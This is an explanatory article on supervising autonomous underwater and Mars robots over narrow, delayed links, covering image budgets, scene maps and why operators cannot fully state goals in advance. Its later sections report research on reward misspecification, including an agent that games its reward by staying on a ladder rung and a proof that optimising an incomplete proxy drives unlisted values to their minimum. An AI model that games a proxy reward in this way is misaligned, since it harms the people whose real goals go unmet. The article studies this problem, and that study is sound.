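# Human oversight of autonomous systems over limited communication links: why operators cannot fully specify goals, and what can be done

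## What does it take to supervise a machine that is mostly out of contact?

In supervised autonomy, a robot acts on its own while an operator (a person or team) sets its goals, answers its questions, monitors it, and intervenes when the communication link allows. Engineers rely on it in the deep sea, under ice and on other planets, where people cannot safely go and the link has too little bandwidth and too much delay for anyone to steer the robot. Much of the difficulty is in setting the goals, because the operator usually has to choose what the robot should look for before anyone has seen the place.

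The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) in Massachusetts, for example, built an untethered vehicle called CUREE (Curious Underwater Robot for Ecosystem Exploration) to study coral reefs. *Robot Goes Fishing* (2023) describes how the team used it to map a site when they knew only its rough boundaries. The robot swam back and forth in parallel lines, two metres above the bottom, while a downward-facing camera took six high-resolution frames a second. That is 21,600 pictures an hour, each covering roughly seven metres by two if the bottom is flat.

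Now suppose the operators wait on a ship, and their only link to the robot is an acoustic modem, which sends data through the water as sound. In the third hour the robot passes a tall coral pillar thick with fish. It photographs the pillar a few times, because its planned line runs past it, and carries on over the sand. Anyone watching the camera would have turned the robot round, but nobody was watching. WHOI's *Autonomous underwater robot discovers hidden coral reef “hotspots”* (2026) describes a real pillar like this one in the US Virgin Islands, with fish densities around it nearly 25 times higher than on the rest of its reef.

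How much the ship can help depends on the link's bandwidth (how many bits per second it carries), its latency (the delay between sending a message and its arrival) and its contact windows (the periods when the robot and the operator can exchange messages). All three are poor underwater. The acoustic system that Girdhar, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Streaming Scene Maps for Co-Robotic Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments*, fitted to their robot peaked at about 10 kilobits per second over a kilometre, far too little for live video. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots*, still count latency and low bandwidth among the basic physical limits on underwater robots.

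### Who decides what, and when

Supervised autonomy divides decisions between a person and a robot. It lies between teleoperation and full autonomy, in which the robot needs no human intervention. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) defines teleoperation as real-time remote control of a robot over a communication network, and warns that delay can degrade the joint performance of person and machine or make it fail.

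| | What the operator decides | What the robot decides | When the operator can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Each movement | Little or nothing | Continuously |
| Supervised autonomy | Goals, limits, answers to the robot's questions | Route, speed, what to record | Before departure and in contact windows |
| Full autonomy | Nothing once the robot has left | Everything its design allows | Before departure only |

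Writers divide these categories differently. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of remotely operated ground robots, use "teleoperation" for the whole range, with supervised autonomy at the top. Below it are direct control, safeguarded control (the robot refuses commands that its sensors show to be dangerous) and shared control (the robot blends the operator's commands with its own planning). Li (2019), in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, treats supervised autonomy as distinct from both teleoperation and full autonomy. Li adds that in real applications "autonomy is always supervised", because people judge the work against expert opinion. The difference is mostly one of terminology, and "teleoperation" has its narrow meaning from here on.

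Li's grading of supervised autonomy matters more for the reef. At the first level, a person sets a target and the robot adjusts itself to reach it. Robots do simple tasks at the second level and specialist tasks at the third, with a person watching continuously at both. Only fourth-level robots have an expert's reliability and consult people when they need to. A robot out of contact gets as little human attention as a fourth-level robot, however reliable it actually is, because the link determines how much people can supervise it.

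### Where supervisory control came from

The idea began in the 1940s, when engineers at Argonne National Laboratory built mechanical arms that let a worker outside a shielded cell handle radioactive material inside it. Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that electrical links and closed-circuit television soon removed the limit on distance. Operating over longer distances introduced delays, which became a practical concern with spaceflight.

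Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), measured how transmission delay affects people operating remote manipulators. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, timed a simple delayed task and found that, under certain circumstances, measurements that did not depend on the delay could predict how long the task would take. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, studied complex tasks and found that most operators adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy without being told to. They made one movement without feedback, then stopped and waited to see the result before making the next.

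The strategy works, but each wait makes the task take longer. If a task needs *T* seconds of movement, and the operator breaks it into *N* moves, each followed by a wait of *d* seconds, the total time is roughly *T* + *Nd*. Over twenty moves, a three-second wait (about the time a signal takes to reach the Moon and return) adds a minute, and a six-hour wait adds five days.

Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed supervisory control for work "on the moon and beyond", in which a computer-controlled remote unit makes limited decisions of its own under supervision from home base. The operator sends instructions instead of individual movements, so one exchange of messages covers many movements. Sheridan notes that this helps even without a communication delay, because a machine on the spot can react to a slipping object faster than a distant person can.

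*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews undersea search, object recovery and manipulation, and examines how the operator's job changes with the degree of automation. According to Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, vehicles without a cable could then only follow simple preprogrammed paths or head for a target. Verplank proposed keeping a person steering, aided by a "predictor" display laid over slow-scan video or sonar pictures. In simulation, the display gave good control in conditions where control was otherwise practically impossible.

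This early work explained how a distant machine can carry out a task that the operator can describe. The 1967 proposal named both delay and an environment the operator cannot observe directly as obstacles, but its solution still depends on a person at home base who can say what the remote unit should do. This assumption is easier to see in Sheridan's later definition, in which the supervisor sends goals, constraints, plans and contingencies, and gets back reports of accomplishments and difficulties and, "as requested, raw sensory data". On the reef, the operator cannot simply request the raw data, and without it may not know which goals to send.

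### The reef survey as a decision problem

For a robot to choose its own route, engineers have to express the choice mathematically. The state is everything relevant to the decision, such as where the robot is and what it has photographed. An action is something the robot can do next, such as swimming a few metres on a given heading. A reward function assigns a number to each result, and planning software searches for the actions expected to bring the largest total reward.

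Jamieson, How and Girdhar (2020), in *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments*, set up the reef problem in this form. Suppose the operator looks at an image $I_i$ and judges it interesting or not. Write the judgment as $\mathcal{I}(I_i)$, equal to 1 for interesting and 0 for not interesting. The reward for the record $X_t$ of places visited and images taken up to time $t$ is then the number of interesting images:

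$$R(X_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathcal{I}(I_i)$$

Only the operator can evaluate $\mathcal{I}$, and only by looking. Jamieson and colleagues assume the operator cannot write $\mathcal{I}$ as a formula, since otherwise the robot would carry the formula on board.

The true objective is what the operator wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. A proxy objective is the stated or learned objective that the robot pursues in its place. Every robot that leaves the ship pursues a proxy. For the lawnmower survey, it was dense coverage of a patch of seabed. The CUREE system that WHOI described in 2026 has a more ambitious proxy, which is to find concentrations of animal activity by combining cameras with underwater microphones. This suits an operator who wants biodiversity hotspots, but it would work badly for one who cared about a silent stretch of diseased coral with no fish on it.

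A reward model is a proxy, often learned from examples. The operator labels some images "interesting" or "not interesting", and a training procedure fits a function that predicts the labels of other images. In the version by Jamieson and colleagues, the function takes a semantic representation, a short list of numbers that describes what an image contains, and returns a value between 0 and 1. To compare two routes, the planner predicts what the camera would record along each and adds up the values.

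Suppose the planner scores ten views on the first route at 0.3 each and ten on the second at 0.2 each. The totals are 3 and 2, so the robot takes the first route. If the operator would have found nothing of interest on that route and five good images on the second, the mission has lost five good images even though the planner added correctly. Misspecification means that the proxy differs from the true objective in a way that changes what the robot does, as it does here.

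A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a model of step-by-step decisions in which some of the relevant state is hidden. The hidden part is often a physical fact, such as the robot's exact position, but in Jamieson and colleagues' model it is the operator's opinion of images the robot already has. Their state has three components, $(X_t, Y_t, L_t)$: the record of places and images, the labels the operator would give to all those images, and the list of images the operator has actually labelled. Most of $Y_t$ is unknown.

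### Before departure, during the mission, after recovery

A person can shape the robot's goals at three moments. The first is before departure, when there is time to think and plenty of bandwidth. In a typical example, Atwill (2017) watched engineers on a 2017 expedition turn the chief scientist's list of coordinates into instructions for Sentry, a deep-sea survey vehicle that WHOI operates. The instructions included heading east for 1.2 kilometres, dropping to 65 metres above the sea floor and switching on the sonar. Such instructions can specify very exactly where to go, but they cannot account for a discovery that nobody has made yet.

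The operator gets all the data only after recovery. NOAA's *Launching AUV Sentry* describes a 24-hour dive, after which the crew recovers the vehicle, recharges it and downloads its data. In the reef model, no one can compute the reward before then, because the operator has to see all the images to add up the sum. The labels from that session can improve the reward model for the next dive, but they come too late to guide the current one. Girdhar and colleagues call the combination of a preplanned path and a review afterwards the most common approach to underwater exploration. They consider it useful for dense, stationary things that a fixed grid will sample representatively, and of limited use for patchy or passing ones. A pillar with 25 times as many fish as its surroundings is a very patchy target, so the approach is poorly suited to it.

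During the mission itself, a message from the operator could still change what the robot does, but there are few chances to send one. Atwill reports that Sentry travelled about 10 kilometres from the ship and had to come back within acoustic range every six hours or so to exchange text messages. On a 24-hour dive, that schedule would allow about three exchanges before recovery. According to WHOI, the acoustic link can return the vehicle's state and the status of its sensors, and the operator can retask the vehicle on the bottom. Without pictures, the operator has only that status information to guide the decision.

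Surfacing to communicate does not help much. Lindzey (2020), an engineer who stood watch during Sentry dives, explains that the vehicle is safer on the sea floor, away from waves, currents and other ships. At the surface its acoustic links stop working, leaving mainly a satellite service that sends its position in text messages, a radio beacon, flashing lights and a radio that is useful within a few hundred metres.

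Where a cable can be used, it would keep the operator in contact with the vehicle. Girdhar and colleagues describe tethered vehicles as perhaps the most common way for scientists to explore the ocean alongside a robot, since a cable relays all the sensor data as it comes in. Cables are harder to use under Arctic ice, because a ship there struggles to hold its position. One vehicle built for those conditions, *Nereid Under Ice*, unspools a hair-thin optical fibre and can still return to open water if the fibre breaks. Underwater gliders instead send samples of their measurements by satellite whenever they surface. Girdhar and colleagues think that suits only quantities that change slowly and take few numbers to describe. Temperature might qualify, but the contents of a reef photograph would not.

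A good decision requires knowing both what is at the site and what matters there. The robot's cameras record what is there, but nothing on board can settle what matters. The operator knows what matters, but the link is too narrow and intermittent to send them every picture. Giving the robot the operator's complete judgment would remove the need to send every picture, but the operator can neither write that judgment as a formula nor, in an unstudied place, supply examples that represent what the robot will find.

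The 2020 model also simplifies by assuming that the operator knows what matters. It gives each image one fixed answer, as if the operator's interests were complete before the dive and never changed. Jamieson's later doctoral thesis, *Enabling Human-Multi-Robot Collaborative Visual Exploration in Underwater Environments* (2024), allows for changing mission priorities, which the robots learn from a person's responses to images taken on site. Scientists studying a new reef often discover what interests them by seeing part of it, but they can't see it for most of the dive.

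## How much can the robot and the operator tell each other?

The acoustic modem mostly determines how much of the reef an operator sees during a dive. WHOI's *Micromodem-2 User's Guide* (2026) lists data rates from 80 to 5,388 bits per second. Error protection takes up most of the signal at the slow settings and little of it at the fast ones. A full packet of data lasts about three seconds and holds 192 bytes at roughly 500 bits per second, or 2,048 bytes at the top rate. A photograph compressed to 20 kilobytes would therefore need 105 packets at the slower rate and 10 at the top rate.

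Some packets fail on the way. The modem checks incoming packets for errors but does not resend any automatically, and WHOI lets the user decide whether to resend them. If one packet in a hundred went missing, a 105-packet photograph would arrive complete at the first attempt about 35% of the time.

Commercial modems are in the same range or somewhat faster. Sonardyne's *Modem 6 (surface)* lists speeds of 200 to 9,000 bits per second, and LinkQuest's *UWM2200 Specifications* lists 14,000 at up to a kilometre. These are manufacturers' figures, so a working vehicle may well get less. Light can carry far more data than sound, but only over short distances. Khalil, Jehangir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* that optical links also depend on clear water and careful alignment.

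Sound travels about 1.5 kilometres per second in seawater, so a message takes under a second to cross one kilometre and about seven seconds to cross the 10 kilometres that separated Sentry from its ship. Contact lasts as long as something on the surface stays in range. Girdhar and colleagues built a small surface vehicle that follows the robot from directly above and relays its messages to the scientists by radio. This maintains contact as long as the surface is free of ice and the sea is calm enough.

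### Mars has more bandwidth and longer delays

According to NASA's *Mars Relay Network*, a radio signal takes about 3 to 22.4 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on the planets' positions. The Curiosity and Perseverance rovers send their data to passing orbiters at up to 2 million bits per second, and the orbiters forward it to Earth. From February to May 2026, the orbiters together relayed about 3,186 megabits a day. That is slightly more than their combined daily average through 2025, even though MAVEN, an orbiter that had carried more than a quarter of the data, stopped communicating in December 2025.

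A link that carries 3,186 megabits a day could send nearly 20,000 photographs of 20 kilobytes each. The real number is lower, because many rover images are bigger and rovers also send a lot of other data. Operators still have to choose what to receive. According to York PVL (2026), a planetary research group at York University in Canada, one orbiter pass cannot always carry everything on the rover, so planners keep track of the passes and decide which data to send first.

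According to NASA slides from 2021, orbiters are in view of Perseverance for only around eight minutes a day. The rovers now seem to get more time than that, since their current volume of 3,186 megabits would take almost 27 minutes to send at full speed, or about 13 minutes per rover.

Without an orbiter, a rover on Mars is no better connected than a robot on the reef. NASA's *Rover Components* lists Perseverance's direct data rate to Earth as at least 160 bits per second, or at least 800 with the largest ground antennas. Commands travel to the rover at at least 500 or 3,000 bits per second, depending on the antenna. According to JPL's *Telecommunications*, operators routinely send these commands each Martian morning, while 99.9% of the science data returns to Earth through the orbiters.

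| Link | Bits per second | Time to send one 20 kB photo |
|---|---|---|
| WHOI modem, slowest setting | 80 | 33 minutes |
| WHOI modem, fastest setting | 5,388 | 30 seconds |
| Sonardyne modem | 200 to 9,000 | 13 minutes to 18 seconds |
| LinkQuest modem, up to 1 km | 14,000 | 11 seconds |
| Perseverance directly to Earth | 160 or 800, at least | 17 or 3 minutes, at most |
| Perseverance to an orbiter | up to 2,000,000 | 0.08 seconds |

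The times leave out propagation delay, lost packets and the pauses between packets.

### What each limit costs the operator

Low bandwidth limits what the operator sees, and latency separately delays corrections. Perseverance has a top speed of about 152 metres an hour. If it sent a picture when Mars was farthest from Earth and kept driving at that speed, it would travel another 113 metres before a reply arrived, even if the operator responded instantly. More bandwidth would not shorten that distance.

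Corrections can also arrive late on the reef, but mostly because bandwidth is low. At 1,000 bits per second, a 20-kilobyte photograph takes 160 seconds to send, and a robot swimming at half a metre per second covers 80 metres in that time. The sound itself crosses a kilometre in well under a second, so a faster modem would remove most of the delay.

Operators can change a robot's goals only when they are in contact with it. About every two years, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, which is called solar conjunction. For the latest one, NASA announced that it would have no contact with any Mars mission from 29 December 2025 to 16 January 2026. NASA explained during the 2021 conjunction that hot gas from the Sun can corrupt commands, so engineers send each spacecraft a list of simple commands to carry out until contact resumes. A rover had to keep its original goals for those 18 days, whatever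 it came across. On Sentry's six-hour schedule, a vehicle that passed the coral pillar an hour after one contact would follow its old goals for another five hours.

Engineers can sometimes gain contact time by accepting a lower data rate. Voss, Chamberlain and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation for the Next-Generation Mars Relay Orbiter*, analysed more than 150 possible orbits for a new relay satellite. Low orbits give the highest data rates, but with short passes and long gaps between them. A satellite about 17,000 kilometres up would stay fixed over one spot and be visible from most of that hemisphere, but its data rates would be about a thousand times lower than from low orbit. Voss and colleagues favour altitudes of 500 to 1,000 kilometres if data volume is the only priority, and 1,500 to 2,000 if the satellite must also help vehicles find their position. They call the choice subjective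 because it depends on how much weight each criterion gets. An operator who wanted to change a rover's goals several times a day might give contact time more weight than they do, since a new order requires very little data.

### An image budget for the reef

Suppose the reef robot dives for eight hours and takes one photograph per second, a sixth of CUREE's rate. It collects 28,800 images. Suppose also that it compresses each one to 20 kilobytes, which is 160,000 bits, and that the modem sustains 1,000 bits per second for the whole dive. One image then takes 160 seconds, and the number that can reach the ship is

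$$\frac{8 \times 3600 \text{ s} \times 1000 \text{ bits/s}}{160{,}000 \text{ bits}} = 180$$

That is 0.6% of the images. If position reports and other telemetry take half the link, the number falls to 90.

Even at higher data rates, the operator would miss more than 90% of the pictures. WHOI's top rate, held for eight hours without an error, would deliver about 970 images, or 3.4% of the total, and the LinkQuest rate would deliver 2,520. The budget also assumes unbroken contact. If the robot came into range for just ten minutes at a time, it could send three photographs per contact.

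The operator's messages can be much smaller. The WHOI modem has a "mini-packet" that lasts less than a second and carries 13 bits of user data. If the two sides have agreed on a code beforehand, 13 bits can pick out one of 8,192 orders, such as "return to the place where you took summary picture 12". Girdhar and colleagues similarly observe that, in general, a fairly narrow link is enough to steer a robot, but conveying the scene well enough for someone to make a high-level decision is difficult. So an operator on the ship can easily tell the robot to turn round, but is much less likely to have learned that there was a reason to.

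### Telemetry and visual summaries

The smallest report is telemetry, a short list of numbers such as the vehicle's position, depth and battery level. Several of these numbers fit in 32 bytes, the smallest standard packet on the WHOI modem. A 20-kilobyte photograph takes up as much data as 625 of those packets.

Even telemetry is partly redundant, because a vehicle that follows its plan is usually where the ship expects it to be. *Compressed Underwater Acoustic Communications for Dynamic Interaction with Underwater Vehicles* (2019) describes a protocol in which the vehicle and the control centre each predict what the other will do, and transmit only when the vehicle's motion or its measurements of the water turn out to be unpredictable. A person can still send high-level commands. The team tested the protocol with an autonomous vehicle and WHOI acoustic modems in a river, a lake and a marine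 park in New Jersey, but not in the deep ocean.

If a vehicle stays silent when it has nothing new to report, the operator on the ship can't tell whether its last packet was lost, unless the protocol adds an occasional check. Prediction also helps little with photographs, because their contents are hard to guess in advance.

Kaeli, Leonard and Singh (2014), in *Visual Summaries for Low-Bandwidth Semantic Mapping with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, proposed that the robot select a few representative photographs during the dive and send them with a simple map. In outline, the robot keeps a small set of pictures that look different from one another. If a new picture resembles none of them, the robot adds it to the set. Otherwise, it records only which picture in the set the new one most resembles.

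On the reef budget, 32 summary pictures would take about 85 minutes to send. The robot needs five bits to record which of the 32 an ordinary picture resembles. Doing this for all 28,800 pictures would take 144,000 bits, which the modem sends in 144 seconds. By giving up one photograph out of the 90, the operator gets a rough description of every picture from the dive.

The quality of the description depends on how the software measures resemblance. A measure based on colour and texture might match the fish-covered pillar to an earlier picture of ordinary coral, because coral fills most of both pictures. The robot would then report the pillar to the ship as another example of coral.

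### Scene maps

Girdhar and colleagues wanted to map the types of seabed in an area where nobody had listed the types in advance. They adapted a topic model, a statistical method that sorts items into categories based on which features tend to occur together. The method is unsupervised, meaning that it doesn't need labelled examples.

The software breaks each camera image into small visual features and treats each feature as a "word" from a fixed vocabulary. It uses the stereo camera and the robot's position to locate each word in three dimensions. It divides the world into equal cells and assigns each word to a topic, or category. The assignment depends on how often that word occurs in the topic elsewhere and which topics are already common nearby.

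The second influence follows a rule known as the Chinese restaurant process, after customers who tend to join the busier tables. Let $n_k$ be the number of words already assigned to topic $k$ in this cell and the cells next to it. Before the software considers what the new word looks like, its chances are

$$P(\text{topic } k) \propto n_k + \alpha, \qquad P(\text{a new topic}) \propto \gamma$$

Suppose the neighbourhood holds eight words from topic 1 and two from topic 2, and these are the only topics so far. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.00001$, the settings the team used for one of its tank maps, the weights are 8.5, 2.5 and 0.00001. The next word therefore has a 77% chance of joining topic 1, a 23% chance of joining topic 2, and about a one-in-a-million chance of starting a new topic. A new topic becomes more likely when the word fits neither existing one, so the list of categories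 can grow as the robot meets new things. A larger $\gamma$ makes new categories more likely, and a larger $\alpha$ makes it easier for a cell to take a category that is common elsewhere but absent nearby. A third setting, $\beta$, controls how narrow a range of visual words each topic covers.

To make this small enough to send by modem, the software labels each cell with the most common topic among its words. It then drops the depth coordinate and draws a picture with one pixel per cell. Each pixel's value is a topic number, or zero if the robot has not been there. The PNG format compresses the picture without further loss, and works especially well when large patches share a topic.

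A topic map of a reef ten metres by ten, with ten-centimetre cells and up to 15 topics, would have 10,000 pixels of four bits each. Sending it at 1,000 bits per second would take roughly 40 seconds before PNG compression, which would reduce the time. Covering the same area with CUREE's frames, which each show seven metres by two, would take at least eight photographs and more than 21 minutes to send.

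Finer categories make a more informative map but a larger file. The same reef might come out as "coral" and "sand", as separate species, or as different parts of one coral. To choose between these, Girdhar and colleagues propose taking expert annotations from a similar site and searching for the settings at which the map's labels $Z$ share the most information with the annotations $A$:

$$I(Z, A) = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} P(k,j)\,\log\frac{P(k,j)}{P(k)\,P(j)}$$

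Here $P(k,j)$ is the fraction of places where the map has label $k$ and the expert wrote $j$. If the reef is half coral and half sand and the labels match the annotations perfectly, the score is one bit (using base-2 logarithms). If the labels are unrelated to the annotations, the score is zero. Splitting a category in two can never lower the score, so the limit on detail has to come from the file size. The annotations are used only to set $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and the robot still learns the categories on site.

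The team tested the method twice, each time with a robot that had no prior knowledge of the site. For the simulated mission, they used real imagery of a ten-metre-square coral reef and tried 36 combinations of the three settings. They scored each map against a photographic mosaic of the reef and an expert's species annotations, then plotted the scores against file size. The maps varied in both score and file size, so an operator could pick settings to suit the link and the scientific question.

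In the tank, a real robot swam a lawnmower pattern over artificial seaweed, stones, sand, grass and a crab while it built its map. An outside camera supplied its position, and although this data was noisy, the map distinguished the surfaces well.

These tests are small, and Girdhar and colleagues call them preliminary. They show that a robot can build a useful map on board and compress it. The rest of the scheme was still a plan in 2019. The operator would look at the map, retrieve a sample photograph for each category, assign values to the categories and broadcast those values to the robot, which would replan its route. Neither test had an operator making decisions from a map, so neither could show whether the maps improve those decisions.

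### Sending the meaning of an image

Engineers now use the term "semantic communication" for the general idea of sending only what matters for a task. Khalil and colleagues write it as

$$s = f_\theta(x, c, q)$$

where $x$ is the raw observation, $c$ is the context (including the state of the network), $q$ is the goal of the application, and $s$ is the short message that results. When a robot inspects a pipeline, $s$ might be the type of defect, its location, its severity and a confidence score. That works well because the operator of a pipeline knows beforehand that cracks and leaks matter.

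On an unexplored reef, the operator has not yet settled on the goal $q$ that the encoder needs to choose what to send. A compact message suits the goal at the time the robot composed it, and Khalil and colleagues warn that compression may discard information that later becomes important for a different task.

The 2026 survey covers work at very different stages. The clearest experimental demonstration it reports sent images underwater by light, using features extracted by a neural network. Other groups have studied acoustic transmission in which a short text and a list of the objects in the scene replace the image. One framework, SAGE, turns an image into text, and a generative model at the other end draws a new image from that text. Another analysis found that the reconstructed meaning can survive some errors in the transmitted text, but that the field needs more realistic models of how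 underwater links fail. Combining this kind of transmission with distributed learning across vehicles has only been proposed so far, and Khalil and colleagues consider image transmission using large language models too demanding to deploy at once on every underwater device.

A 100-character caption is about 800 bits, a two-hundredth of a 20-kilobyte photograph, so captions for all 28,800 pictures could be sent in about six and a half hours. Redrawing the scene from a caption is riskier because, according to the survey, the result may look plausible but be wrong in its details. Given "coral pillar with many fish", a generative model will draw a convincing pillar and convincing fish, but their species and number may not match what the camera recorded. An operator who judged the site from that picture would be relying partly on how the model draws a typical reef.

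Another line of work tries to avoid a fixed list of things to report. Singh's 2025 MIT doctoral thesis, *Underwater Semantic Simultaneous Localization and Mapping*, develops maps made of individual objects, which are compact enough for narrow links. The detector can pick out objects that were not in its training data, so an unfamiliar animal may appear on the map. On underwater and land datasets, the method recognised places from the objects in them, accurately and in real time. These results are good evidence that such maps help a vehicle find its way, but they don't show whether the maps help an operator decide what to look for.

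Planetary robotics has even less evidence to draw on, because its simulators mostly omit the communication link. *Simulation for Planetary Robotic Perception and Autonomy* (Kim and Kim, 2026) examined 24 simulation works published since 2020 and found none that explicitly modelled communication limits. The closest was one that displays whether there is a line of sight. A reporting scheme that performs well in the other 23 has not been tested against a missed pass or a full data buffer.

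### When a map is enough, and when only the picture will do

Each of these summaries can leave out information that would have changed the operator's mind. The scene map does so in at least two ways. Each cell keeps only its most common topic, so a cell with sixty visual words from sand and ten from a crab is labeled as sand, with no sign of the crab. The map also drops the depth coordinate, so the tall pillar would appear only as a small patch of coral.

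A category map still works well when the operator already knows what the categories mean and wants to know where they are or how much of each there is. The operator can use the map to find the edge of a reef, estimate how much of a site is bare sand, or send the robot to the largest patch of seagrass. Errors in a few cells hardly matter for these decisions. The map may even be better than photographs here, since 90 scattered pictures would give a poor idea of where one kind of seabed ends and another begins.

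A label such as "Topic 9" is of little use until the operator has seen an example of that category, so Girdhar and colleagues let the operator retrieve sample images. Each image takes 160 seconds to send, which is acceptable for one or two images per new category.

Operators also need photographs when the important difference lies within a category. Healthy and diseased coral, for example, may share most of their visual features and end up under one topic, in which case the map does not distinguish them. Operators likewise need photographs to assess a single object, such as a rare animal or a piece of wreckage, and before committing the robot to a major decision, such as using the rest of its battery on one spot.

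Sending sample images only partly solves the problem, because someone or something has to pick the samples. If the software picks the most typical member of each category, the operator sees ordinary coral and concludes that all of it is ordinary. Picking the oddest members is more likely to turn up the pillar, but also uses up some of the 90 photographs on blurred frames and passing shadows. The robot could instead choose images by how much the operator's answer would teach it, but it would then need some model of what the operator values.

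## Why can the operator not state the whole objective before departure?

The easiest time to give the robot a model of what the operator values is before departure, while it is on the ship's deck and a cable can copy a terabyte to its disks in a few hours. Sending the same terabyte through the water at 1,000 bits per second would take about 250 years. On deck, the operator can load any amount of data, but only about what they already know. There is more to know during the dive, but the link can carry very little of it.

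The operator cannot state the whole objective before departure for four reasons. Operators recognise interesting things that they cannot describe in a formula. Nobody has seen the place where the system is going. The list of things that matter is incomplete. Discoveries also change the goals.

### What the operator cannot write, has not seen, forgets, or does not want yet

Software receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. Jamieson and colleagues point out that sensor noise or a slight change in lighting can make those numbers very different for two nearly identical pictures. A marine biologist may spot diseased coral at a glance, but a formula for detecting it would have to work for every species, at every angle and in murky water. Using a semantic representation, which describes the picture with a short list of topic numbers, doesn't solve the problem, because the operator can't tell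 from those numbers whether the picture is interesting.

The usual workaround is to learn the formula from the operator's choices. But people often choose something because of what it leads to. A biologist might label pictures of a reef's outer edge "interesting" because fish-covered pillars tend to stand there, and a reward model trained on those labels would score the edge highly even where there are no pillars.

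Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) that even a slight confusion of this kind can lead to very poor results. In their example, an agent (a program that chooses actions) can reach a valuable goal only through an intermediate step where it loses 1 point, and must then wait a long time before it can try again. Suppose the goal is worth 20 points and the wait lasts 100 turns on average. An agent that keeps pursuing the goal gains 19 points about every 102 turns, or about 0.19 a turn. If the reward model wrongly assigns 1 point to the intermediate step, the agent can stay there forever and score 1 point per turn under that model, while actually losing 1 point per turn. Something similar happened in an experiment they cite, where an agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung.

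The reef robot is less likely to get stuck like this, because Jamieson and colleagues count only unique observations and their planner deducts the scores of places the robot has already visited. But the robot could still spend the whole dive following the edge.

Even a perfect formula for known reefs may not cover a new one. If the site has a sponge that nobody on the ship has seen before, the operator could not have labelled a picture of it. Using pictures from other reefs instead risks preparing the robot for the wrong mix of scenes. Jamieson and colleagues make a related objection to an earlier planner that required the operator to put their knowledge of the field into a probability model in advance. They consider that planner of limited use as a general tool for unknown environments.

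Operators also leave out things they already know. Someone who asks for pictures of fish and coral may not think to add that the robot should keep its thrusters away from the coral, or that an abandoned fishing net is worth photographing. They would probably remember if they had another week to prepare.

More preparation would not help the operator state a goal that doesn't exist yet. Suppose the biologist planned to count fish, but the twelfth picture to arrive shows a band of freshly dead coral. The biologist now wants to find out where the band begins before counting fish.

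In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish empirical uncertainty, which is ignorance of the world, from specification uncertainty, which a person has when they could in principle write something down but have not had the time. They treat all uncertainty about preferences as specification uncertainty, which implies that a person with enough time could write out everything they want. This account fits the forgotten fishing net but fits the dead coral poorly, because the wish to trace the band depends on a fact about the reef that the biologist had yet to learn.

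The operator's time on deck is also limited. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025), a paper on training AI systems from human feedback, describes how people compress their values into judgments, and then compress those judgments into answers that a machine can use. It therefore treats the person as a part of the channel with limited capacity. An operator who labelled one picture per second for eight hours would produce 28,800 yes-or-no answers, or 3.6 kilobytes, which even the reef robot's modem could carry in half a minute.

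### What an incomplete list can cost

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens when an operator omits something from the stated objective. It models the world as $L$ attributes that the operator cares about, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. The true objective $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. Limited resources impose a constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute, so once the resources are fully in use, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute $i$ also has a minimum value $b_i$.

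The operator gives the robot a proxy objective that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes. The robot then keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

They prove in Theorem 1 that if this process settles at a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its floor. If an unlisted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute by some $\delta$. That would increase the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

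An attribute at its floor is not always a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which it can be. For every level of utility $u$, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good,

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\},$$

has to be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is equivalent to a guarantee of failure. Take any incomplete proxy and any level $u$, however bad. If the floor of an unlisted attribute is low enough, full optimisation of the proxy ends with the true objective at $u$ or below. A better optimisation method doesn't help, because the result covers every route to the proxy's maximum.

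Their illustration is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true objective is the sum of the four, and the constraint is that their squares add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers put only those two in the proxy. Suppose the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and the system shifts resources evenly towards the listed pair:

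| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy objective | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimizing the proxy works well at first, but then goes too far. As the proxy score rose by its last 0.14 points, the score for what the designers wanted fell by almost 2 points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same eventual loss for every pair of attributes they could have put in the proxy.

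On the reef, the scarce resource is mostly dive time. If the operator lists only fish and healthy coral, a robot that optimises fully will spend no time on diseased coral. At worst, the operator gets no pictures of it, as would have happened without a robot, so the only loss is a missed opportunity. Physical damage can be much worse. A robot rewarded for sharp close-ups but not told to keep its distance could break coral that took decades to grow.

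### Updating the list from a distance

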